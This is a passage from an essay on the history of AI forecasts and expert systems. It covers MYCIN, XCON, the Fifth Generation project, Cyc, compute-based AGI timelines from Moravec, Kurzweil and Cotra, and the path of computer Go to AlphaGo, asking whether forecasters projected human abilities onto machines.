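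The Stanford team tested MYCIN unusually well for the time. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who did not know the program's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription.

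Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten prescriptions for each case. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most raters approved, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
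| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN led the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, so the result is better evidence that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. All the scores were low partly because the raters disagreed. In one case, four raters prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable.

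The test was fair to the doctors, but it covered only part of their job. Every patient had meningitis, and someone had already examined them and written down the findings. The test could not show how MYCIN would handle a patient whose illness lay outside its rules. Yu and colleagues drew a suitably modest conclusion, that the program could be a valuable resource for doctors with limited experience of particular infections. They left open whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible.

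### R1 pays its way

MYCIN never went into routine use, but R1 did. Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, sold machines in so many configurations that some orders combined parts that didn't work together or left out essential ones. In *The Formative Years*, John McDermott describes how R1 corrected an order and then drew diagrams showing where each of the 90 or so components should go. The company had failed to automate the job with conventional programs. It began using R1 regularly in January 1980 and called it XCON.

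Estimates of R1/XCon's savings differ. Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, gives 40 million dollars a year by 1986. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* and *Configuration with R1/XCon* both give 25 million, and the latter adds that the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95 to 98%. Even the lower figure would have impressed other companies. By 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and by Russell and Norvig's account the AI industry had grown from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions.

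### The promises: medicine, Japan and Cyc

Ambitious forecasts about computers in medicine predated MYCIN. In 1970 the physician William Schwartz wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that computers would probably augment, and in some cases largely replace, the intellectual work of doctors, and that health care might be basically different by 2000. In 1984 *Fortune* magazine reported that supporters of expert systems imagined pooling the knowledge of many specialists in a program "superior to any doctor". The magazine correctly judged that this was "almost certainly years and years away". In 1995 doctors still made diagnoses, though computers helped with some.

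In 1981, Japan's government announced the most ambitious plan, a ten-year project to produce a "fifth generation" of computers in which many processors would work in parallel on programs written as statements of logic. The planners aimed for at least 100 million logical inferences per second. They also wanted machines that could converse with their users and translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

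Feigenbaum and McCorduck warned that Japan could come to dominate the computer industry by building intelligent machines, and urged the United States to start its own national effort. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and Britain restored AI funding that it had cut in the 1970s.

The Japanese project ended in 1992 with working parallel machines and a large body of software, but without the conversation and translation it had promised. American companies, meanwhile, led the world in personal computers and software. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had reasoned largely from Japan's record in other industries and its willingness to fund long-term research. This part of their forecast could have been made about any advanced product. The project's planners bet that fast logical inference would provide the basis for understanding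 language. Their theory of intelligence was much like the one Hubert Dreyfus had accused AI's founders of holding, and a person could believe it without expecting machines to resemble people in any other way.

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc at the new American consortium in 1984. Lenat thought that expert systems failed outside their specialties because they lacked everyday facts that nobody writes down, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. He planned to have people enter these facts by hand for about ten years, after which the program would have enough of them to learn most of the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that the work would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

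In the mid-1990s people were still entering Cyc's knowledge by hand. The collection eventually grew to millions of statements, but Cyc did not reach the point where it could learn by reading instead. Lenat began the project from the observation that programs with expert skill lacked common sense, so he had not assumed that expert skill brought common sense with it. He underestimated how many facts Cyc would need and expected too much from them. The last step of his plan, learning by reading, may have involved projection. People with ordinary background knowledge can usually learn from an encyclopedia, and he may have expected the same of a program with that knowledge. But this is an inference about Lenat's thinking, and his ten-year schedule rested mainly on a count of facts and the time needed to enter them.

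### What MYCIN left out

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, described the gap that Lenat hoped to fill. He called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original purpose and usually gave no sign when they reached their limits.

In McCarthy's example, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline, and nothing else, for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die from severe fluid loss long before that. A doctor would know to replace the fluid, and McCarthy expected that anyone using the program would do so without being told.

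The mistake follows from what MYCIN could represent. The program had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It stored many facts about the current patient, but had no general concept of a patient and never compared patients. Its rules led from findings to drugs without representing what the drugs would do to the patient. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, McCarthy points out that nobody could ask the program what would happen if the patient took penicillin, or when the patient was likely to go home.

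Any doctor who prescribes for meningitis as well as a Stanford specialist also knows that patients can die, and can say roughly what a drug will do. Anyone who saw MYCIN's ratings and concluded that it was nearly ready to practise medicine was projecting these other abilities onto the program. The label "expert" made this projection easier, as Drew McDermott's 1976 warning about wishful names would suggest.

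At least one person made the mistake explicitly. The AI researcher Roger Schank recalled a conversation with a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. When Schank said he did not much believe in expert systems, the developer was surprised. He thought it sounded terrific to put in everything somebody knows and have "the thing be just like a person". Schank objected that nobody knew how to do that yet, and the developer replied that this was what expert systems were. His business plan depended on a mistaken belief about existing products, which he could have corrected by looking at MYCIN's rules.

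One enthusiastic developer's view does not show that a whole industry thought this way. Others hoped for a program superior to any doctor, but *Fortune* did not report their reasons, so attributing the assumption to them is an inference. They may instead have thought that ten specialists' rules would be better than one specialist's, which is true of some narrow problems.

### The panel on the "AI winter"

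Schank told that story at a conference in 1984, on a panel about whether expectations had risen too high. Drew McDermott, who chaired the panel, described what some researchers were calling an "AI winter". In his worst case, according to the transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), within five years the American military's AI programme would collapse, the Fifth Generation project and every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to get funding. He thought even a milder version was unlikely.

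The milder version of the downturn happened, as an archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*, records: the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, the military programme ended new AI spending in 1988, and the Fifth Generation's original goals quietly disappeared in the 1990s. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for the military research agency DARPA, had correctly told the panel that some companies would fail, but he had also said that government funding would hold up and probably grow.

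Schank expected the trouble to come from big business. Large companies were setting up AI groups, often staffed by people who had read only a book or two on the subject. He predicted that the companies' presidents would complain to the government when these groups produced less than they had hoped. His forecast depended on inexperienced staff and impatient executives, not on any view about how machines think.

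John McDermott, who had built R1, disagreed with the panel's chair, Drew McDermott. In his experience, people who talked as if computers could do anything became cautious when he asked how a program could help with their own work, and he was often the one who suggested a larger role for it. He thought disappointed customers would become better informed rather than walk away. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University blamed a different error, the belief that a simple design only needed scaling up, for example with 30,000 rules or faster machines. A forecaster can make that mistake, as Herbert Simon did with chess, without comparing the program to a person.

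Muehlhauser's reading of the period also counts against projection as a general explanation. He concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial products, and that few experts then discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The forecasts he examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but was mostly about how hard it was to make even simple programs work.

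The narrow forecasts were also partly right. R1 saved money for years. A manager who bought an expert system in 1985 to check orders or find faults in machinery was predicting only that it could do that task, and could be wrong without having assumed that the program thought like a person.

### Upkeep and cheaper computers

Many buyers lost that bet because the systems were expensive to keep running. Stephen Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes Digital's experience from the inside. The program that arrived from Carnegie Mellon University in 1980 had about 750 rules, and Digital could not simply switch it on. A new maintenance group needed about a year and much help from the university before it could take over. Digital later gave such staff a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

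The problem grew as XCON grew. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway 1987) reports that the program had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, which is roughly 60 a week. XCON still worked satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to alter, and Digital was rewriting it in a new language. MYCIN had the same weakness on a smaller scale. McCarthy noted that someone would have to add information about the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, which scientists identified too late to be included in its rules, and that it returned "unrecognized response" when given the names of unfamiliar bacteria.

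This explanation overlaps a little with projection. Human experts keep up with their field largely by themselves, so a buyer who took the word "expert" literally might have budgeted as if the system would too. But buyers of ordinary software also underestimate maintenance, and Digital's engineers, who had worked with AI laboratories for years, were unlikely to think that R1 would learn about the company's new products by itself. High upkeep explains why many systems were not worth their cost even when their advice was good.

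The collapse of 1987 had an even simpler cause. Much AI software was written in the language Lisp, and several companies sold expensive computers designed to run it. By the late 1980s, other manufacturers sold general-purpose workstations that ran Lisp well enough for much less money. A maker of Lisp machines could therefore go out of business even if its customers' expert systems all worked perfectly.

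## Forecasts from the computing power of the brain, 1988 to 2026

Some forecasters extrapolated from the falling price of computing. They estimated how much computing the brain does, extended the trend in computing power per dollar, and from these predicted the year when an affordable computer would match the brain's computing power.

Hans Moravec came to this method after trying, in the early 1970s, to give a computer stereoscopic vision using a mainframe that was far too slow. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that his adviser, John McCarthy, believed existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec guessed that the brain performs about a trillion operations per second, a million times what the mainframe could do. Colleagues found this horribly pessimistic. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the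 scale of the Apollo moon programme could reach that speed in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec later replaced this guess with a calculation. The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement, and programmers had written robot vision software that does much the same. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the software to put a price on the tissue:

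1. The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each reporting on one patch of the image, and it does so about ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such signal.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 instructions per second, or one billion.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100,000 billion instructions per second, or 10^14.

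The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that nerve tissue does about the same amount of computing everywhere. The result also depends on how one measures size. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The 1998 paper puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neuron count with those figures would have given 10^12.

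Moravec checked the result against chess. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each of Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to a computer running about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game, in which case the two should have been about equally matched, and they were. But nobody had measured how much of a brain a chess champion uses, and if Deep Blue had needed to be ten times faster to match Kasparov, a third would have sounded plausible too.

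### What a thousandfold error does to the date

An estimate this rough would be useless for most purposes, but exponential growth makes it less harmful here. If computers double in speed every *T* years, an error by a factor of *k* moves the date by

*T* × log₂(*k*) years.

A thousandfold error is almost exactly ten doublings. In 1998 a robotics program could typically run about 500 million instructions per second, so computers had to become 200,000 times faster, or double 17.6 times, to reach 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Those three rates give the following dates.

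| Doubling time | Date if the brain estimate is right | If it is 1,000 times too high | If it is 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 | 2006 | 2026 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2009 | 2039 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2013 | 2053 |

The assumed doubling time affects the forecast date about as much as the estimate of the brain's computing power does. More importantly, these dates are for when hardware will be powerful enough. AI also requires the right program, and the method provides no way to estimate when someone will have it.

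Moravec thought the program would follow the hardware. He argued that AI had made little progress in its first thirty years because researchers bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones, and so stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. Once the computing power available to researchers began to double every year, programs started to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles.

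### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

Moravec's date depends on the computer's price. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2010. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives 2010 as his original date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any mental work a person can. Moravec recalled in 2004 that the book's calculation pointed to a $10,000 computer in 2020 or 2030.

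By 1998 Moravec had decided that only cheap computers mattered to his forecast, since nobody would devote a machine worth twenty million dollars "to develop one ersatz-human". He expected home computers to reach 10^14 before 2030, but allowed more time for the intelligence itself. In *Rise of the Robots*, an article for general readers, he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. The AI Futures Project puts his revised date at 2040.

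Ray Kurzweil, whose chess forecast had come close, used a higher figure for the brain, 2 × 10^16 operations per second, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023. His figure is 200 times Moravec's, but fewer than eight doublings would close the gap, and he expected computers to improve faster than Moravec did. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, reasoned in a similar way. Around 2000, both Kurzweil and Legg forecast AGI for the late 2020s. Their agreement is weak evidence for that date, because they were extending the same trend and had similar ideas about the brain. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the published AI forecasts he examined came from three groups, one of them a tight-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s.

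Kurzweil's wider record is mixed. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh asked volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The volunteers rated a little over 40% of them true or weakly true and about half false or weakly false, while Kurzweil's own count was 86% correct. In a second round, volunteers accepted only about a quarter of his predictions for 2019. Forty percent is quite respectable for specific claims made ten years ahead. But many of the predictions were about products and habits, such as whether people would dictate most of their writing, so the grades measure Kurzweil's sense of what people would adopt more than his calculations of the brain's computing power.

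### Training a network instead of running a brain

By 2020 the leading AI systems were neural networks, and training one took far more computation than running it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, therefore asked when a project could afford the *total* number of operations needed to train a "transformative" network, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec had asked when a computer would perform as many operations *per second* as a brain.

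Nobody knew that total, so Cotra looked for a biological process that had already produced a general intelligence and counted its operations. She considered several candidates, which she called anchors. A summary by the research institute Epoch AI gives their median values and the weight she put on each.

| Anchor | What comes from biology | Operations to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's operations from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
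| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's speed | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's speed | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's speed | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's speed and the genome's size | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covered the possibility that all of these were much too low.

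The lifetime anchor is the closest to Moravec's method. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so at his rate of 10^14 operations per second, a brain performs 10^23 operations while growing up. Training the text generator GPT-3 took roughly the same number, and GPT-3 did not have an effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's median is far higher, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

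Cotra gave most of the weight in her forecast to the neural network anchors, which take only one number from biology. She assumed a network that does as much computing per second of experience as a brain does, and gave it as many adjustable parameters as existing networks that compute at that rate have. She used experiments with such networks to estimate how many training examples it would need. She then guessed how long each example lasts, which she called the horizon. A program's prediction of the next word can be checked at once, but it might take a year to judge a decision by a program that runs a company. Her horizons ran from one second to a billion seconds, and she considered this the largest uncertainty in the report.

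For the evolution anchor, she supposed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a tiny worm.

The rest of the model concerns computing and spending, not brains. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that spending on one training run could grow to 1% of the largest economy's output. The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and she gave 2050 as her median. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised the chance by 2030 to 15% and moved the median to about 2040. Her reasons included surprisingly fast progress and her view that training with short horizons was more likely to be enough than she had thought.

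### The 20-watt objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach in a dialogue with invented lines for Moravec and Open Philanthropy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more sensible only because people know less about how they use it.

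He pointed to one well-understood difference. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, while a chip can perform billions of steps one after another. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* added that evolution may have given people large brains to make up for scarce data, since an animal can double its experience only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast. An engineer can instead collect more text and use a smaller network.

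In Yudkowsky's view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters had a graph of only the first. He had made the same mistake himself as a teenager in 1999, when he wrote that 2020 was the most realistic estimate.

Researchers had found that networks improve in a regular way as they are trained with more computation, which is a fairly good reason to compare computation rather than watts. There were also rough matches between machines and simpler animals. By Moravec's conversion, a self-driving van of the 1990s had the computing power of a housefly, and it could follow a road but not do much else. Yudkowsky replied to this kind of argument that supercomputers should then match the agility and vision of spiders, which they did not.

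Another defence is that Cotra's number is a ceiling. Epoch AI calls training one giant network an unusually brute-force approach, so if anybody finds a way that needs less computation, AI will come sooner. Yudkowsky answered that the number is a ceiling only if the brute-force approach works, and he suspected it would not. He expected a scaled-up GPT to stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3.

This expectation has held up poorly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, finds that progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation and that no new approach has replaced neural networks. But Yudkowsky also thought that 2050 was too late, and the review agrees with him about that.

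Cotra's main mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200%. Combined with growth in hardware and spending, this multiplied the effective computation behind the leading systems by 10.7 a year, compared with the roughly 3.6 her assumptions implied. She had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs in which the computation needed had halved every 16 months, and she assumed a slower rate to be cautious.

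In a simplified version of her calculation, which starts from 10^23 operations in 2020, growth of 3.6 times a year reaches the medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10^34 in 2041, while growth of 10.7 times a year reaches it in 2031. At the faster rate, a thousandfold error in the anchor would move the date by only about three years.

### Is it projection?

A forecaster can use the brain as a unit of measurement without believing that machines think like people. Moravec noted that Deep Blue "was not designed to think like a human" but still used it as evidence. He also did not assume that tasks easy for people would be easy for machines. He pictured human skills as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, handling objects and dealing with people on the highest peaks. He expected computers to reach the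 peaks last, although people find those skills easiest.

But the arithmetic cannot show that a computer as fast as a brain will be able to do what a brain does. A forecaster who treats the software as a detail assumes that a machine with the brain's computing power will also have its abilities. This is projection of linked abilities. It resembles the hope that the perceptron would lead to a brain-like mind because its parts were brain-like, except that the forecaster reasons from speed instead of structure.

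Yudkowsky, although a critic, gives Moravec the better argument that human engineers are not hopeless compared with evolution, so they could probably match its product with ten or a hundred times the computation. This claim about engineers may be too optimistic, but it doesn't depend on the finished machine working like a person.

Moravec and Kurzweil could not have arrived at dates without a figure for the brain's computing power, so their forecasts do depend on a human quantity. Whether they also assumed that enough computing power would bring human abilities with it can only be inferred, and Moravec's long discussion of learning programs suggests that he did not think the software would follow automatically from the hardware. Cotra more clearly did not assume that a machine must match a brain, since her anchors range from 10^28 to 10^41. Her largest known error was in a quantity unrelated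 to people.

### The dates and the reasons in late 2026

The forecast of AGI by 2010 was wrong, and hardware was not the obstacle. Several supercomputers had passed 10^13 operations per second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed with 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars. Moravec answered that robotics researchers could not use those machines. By then he had also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold.

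His later hardware forecast was good. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the RTX 5080, a $999 graphics card that performs about 56 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations per second. That is a little over half of the 10^14 he expected in home computers before 2030. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 operations per second in 2023, which is still far off.

No machine can yet do everything an adult can, but the forecasts of AGI for the late 2020s still have a few years to come true, and they look much more plausible than they did in 2000. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes systems that can often complete very large software projects if the results are easy to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts based on computing power now centre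 on the 2030s. If that is right, Kurzweil and Legg were at most about a decade too early, and Cotra's 2050 was one to two decades too late. The AI Futures Project thinks the method has "a surprisingly good track record" compared with what most people at the time would have said.

The reasoning behind the forecasts has held up less well than the dates. Moravec and Kurzweil were right that AI would depend heavily on cheap computing, which many of their contemporaries doubted. But the moment when a $1,000 computer matches a brain in computing power turned out to have no special importance. The computer's abilities depend on the network someone loads onto it, and that network is trained elsewhere. Training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 operations, which would have taken a computer running at Moravec's 10^14 operations per second about 800 years.

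In 1998 Moravec wrote that large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the learning and then copy the results into every robot. His dates did not account for the computation this training would require, which Cotra made the basis of her forecast in 2020. The AI Futures Project has since stopped using comparisons with the brain. It now estimates the computation AGI will need from the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, which it considers better evidence.

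## Go, 1997 to 2026

After Deep Blue's victory, people who doubted machines turned from chess to Go, a board game invented in China more than 2,500 years ago. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In 1997 a keen beginner could soon learn to beat any Go program. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

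### Why chess search did not work

Deep Blue looked ahead through the possible moves and scored the positions it reached. Go makes both steps much harder. A player has about 200 legal moves on an average turn, compared with 35 in chess, according to The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), published two months after Kasparov's defeat. Looking four half-moves ahead therefore means examining 1.6 billion positions instead of 1.5 million. Even with good pruning, a Go program as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half to look fourteen half-moves ahead.

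Scoring a position was the bigger problem. A chess program can start by adding up the pieces, but in Go the number of stones has almost no connection with who will win, as Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* points out. The result depends on which groups of stones are "alive", meaning the opponent cannot capture them, and a single stone can decide that. Hsu, Deep Blue's designer, estimated in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that a program might have to search up to a million positions to determine whether one group is alive. A typical game can have more than ten such groups at once, and whether each survives can affect its neighbours.

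### A hundred years

The Times quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, as saying that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". His reason was that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months.

Others in the article attributed the programs' weakness to the human abilities they lacked. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest programs, called brute-force search worthless for Go and said, "You have to make a program play smart like a person." The newspaper wrote that a decent program would need "the kind of intuitive knowledge that is the hallmark of human intelligence", and that a computer beating a human champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing.

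Fotland and the newspaper saw one machine method fail and concluded that only the human method was left, which is projection of method. The newspaper's remark about a future victory is projection of linked abilities, because it treats skill at Go as a sign of general intelligence. Hut's own reason depends on neither assumption. He compared programs with people only to show how weak the programs were. He was right about that, but a program's weakness in one year doesn't show how fast programs are improving, and his estimate of a century was about eighty years too long. He may also have thought that programs would need human intuition, which would help explain the estimate, but this is an inference.

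Fotland had followed his own advice. His program recognized some 1,100 patterns of stones, used about 200 strategic ideas such as "attack a weak group", and evaluated only five or ten moves each turn. In 1998 the computer scientist Martin Müller let it place 29 handicap stones before the game began and still won.

### Playing at random to the end

The method that made Go programs much stronger, Monte Carlo tree search, imitated people less. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, explain how it avoids scoring unfinished positions. The program builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps:

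1. Follow promising moves through the tree until reaching its edge.
2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Record the win or loss at every position along the path through the tree.
4. Add one new position to the tree.

If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time, and after move B only 54% of the time, A is probably the better move.

In the first step, the program has to divide its time between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. A standard rule from 2006, called UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

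w/n + c√(ln N / n),

where *w* is the number of wins in *n* simulations of that move, *N* is the number of simulations from the position, and *c* sets how much the program explores. Suppose *c* is 1, move A has won 36 of 60 simulations and move B has won 5 of 10. A scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87 and B scores 0.50 + 0.65 = 1.15, so the program tries B next, although A has the better record. As the simulations of B accumulate, its bonus shrinks.

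In its simplest form, the method needs only the rules of the game. Schaeffer and colleagues built Fuego, a program of this kind, and call the approach "intelligence-free artificial intelligence". In August 2009, Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, a top professional, in an even game on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, programs still needed a handicap. The following wins come from a talk by Müller (2015), *Computer Go Research*, and from the list of matches kept by computer-go.info.

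| Year | Program | Opponent | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath | Ing Cup challenger | 17 |
| 1995 | Handtalk | Ing Cup challenger | 13 |
| 1997 | Handtalk | Ing Cup challenger | 11 |
| 2009 | MoGo | Chou Chun-hsun | 7 |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki | 4 |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto | 4 |
| 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun | 4 |

The last four opponents all held the highest professional rank. The Ing Cup challengers of the 1990s were mostly trainees, about three stones weaker.

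### Ten more years

Rémi Coulom, a pioneer of Monte Carlo tree search, wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. After it beat Yoda in 2014, a Wired reporter asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he answered, adding that he did not like to make predictions. The resulting article, *The Mystery of Go* (2014), warned that even ten years might be too optimistic. AlphaGo beat a professional in an even game in 2015 and Lee Sedol in 2016, so Coulom's estimate was about eight years too long.

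Projection cannot explain this error. Coulom's program chose its moves by counting the results of simulated games, and he expected a machine to win eventually. He did not mention intuition or anything else about people in his answer. He knew that the best programs were four stones behind and that progress had slowed, so ten years was a sensible guess. He did not foresee how quickly a new method would close the gap.

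Some Go players were more doubtful than the programmers. Will Lockhart, who directed a documentary about the game, told Wired that people who knew how strong professionals were felt "not so sure" that computers would ever catch up. Their doubt may have been about the size of the gap rather than about human minds. In a blog discussion of the article, one commenter asked whether anybody had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own play. He thought this combination, which AlphaGo later used, would be interesting but would not match the best existing programs.

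Müller was also cautious in his 2015 talk, weeks before AlphaGo's first professional match. He said that programs were still far behind the best humans, quoted a colleague's estimate that one would win a match in less than ten years, and added that it might not happen at all. He also listed combining tree search with neural networks that predict good moves as an open problem, which DeepMind was about to show it had solved.

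Hsu had come much closer in 2007, when he forecast that a machine would play at world-champion level within ten years. He expected it to use brute force. Besides alpha-beta pruning, he relied on a shortcut in which the program stops examining a line if a player who is well ahead would still be ahead after skipping a turn. Together the two shortcuts would reduce 200 choices per turn to the equivalent of about four. He also planned to reuse the results of local fights and run the search on hardware a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

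According to Wired, Hsu thought that Monte Carlo methods would not play a significant part in beating the best humans. AlphaGo did so by his deadline, using Monte Carlo tree search. Hsu had avoided projecting human methods onto the machine, and had warned that early chess programmers lost years by imitating people, but the success he predicted came about for different reasons than he gave.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

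AlphaGo added two neural networks to the tree search. According to Atlas Obscura's *Finally, A Computer Beat a Human Champion in the Game of Go*, the *policy network* picks out a few moves worth considering, and the *value network* evaluates positions.

The policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players in games from an internet server, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position, which gave the program the scoring function that nobody had managed to write by hand. DeepMind trained it on games of self-play.

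The search still followed the four steps of Monte Carlo tree search. But it gave a larger exploration bonus to moves that the policy network assigned a high probability, so it spent little time on the rest. When it reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none, though Fan won two of five informal games played with less time per move. The match against Lee followed in March 2016, and in May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by three games to none.

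The most famous move of the Lee match was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game, a stone placed unusually far from the edge of the board. Some professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's policy network had estimated a chance of about one in ten thousand that a human would play it, but the search found that it led to good positions. Lee won the fourth game with a move estimated to be about as unlikely, to which AlphaGo responded badly.

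The commentators of 1997 were right that brute force alone would not win at Go. AlphaGo's networks recognized promising moves and positions without calculating every consequence, which is roughly what players mean by intuition. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) described the aim as algorithms that tackle problems "in ways similar to humans". However, the commentators had treated this skill as part of human intelligence, but a network could learn it for Go alone.

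A version of the program announced in October 2017 learned without human examples, entirely by playing against itself, and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, takes 2017 as a reasonable date for programs reaching the top human level, at least thirty years after they had passed human beginners.

### Would a trend line have given the date?

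The handicaps in the table allow a rough test of forecasting by extrapolation. Programs gained three stones from 2009 to 2012. At that rate, they would have gained the remaining four by 2016, the year of the Lee match. But they had gained no more by 2014, and extrapolating from 2009 to 2014 puts an even game in late 2020. With no further gain by 2015, the projected date moves to 2023.

A forecaster who extrapolated the trend in 2014 or 2015 would therefore have predicted a date some five to seven years too late, only a little better than Coulom's forecast. By 1997, programs had gained six stones in six years and were about fourteen behind the best professionals, so the same method would have predicted 2011, which was closer than Hut's guess. But these estimates rest on very few games, and Müller's 29-stone victory shows how unreliable the early games were as evidence.

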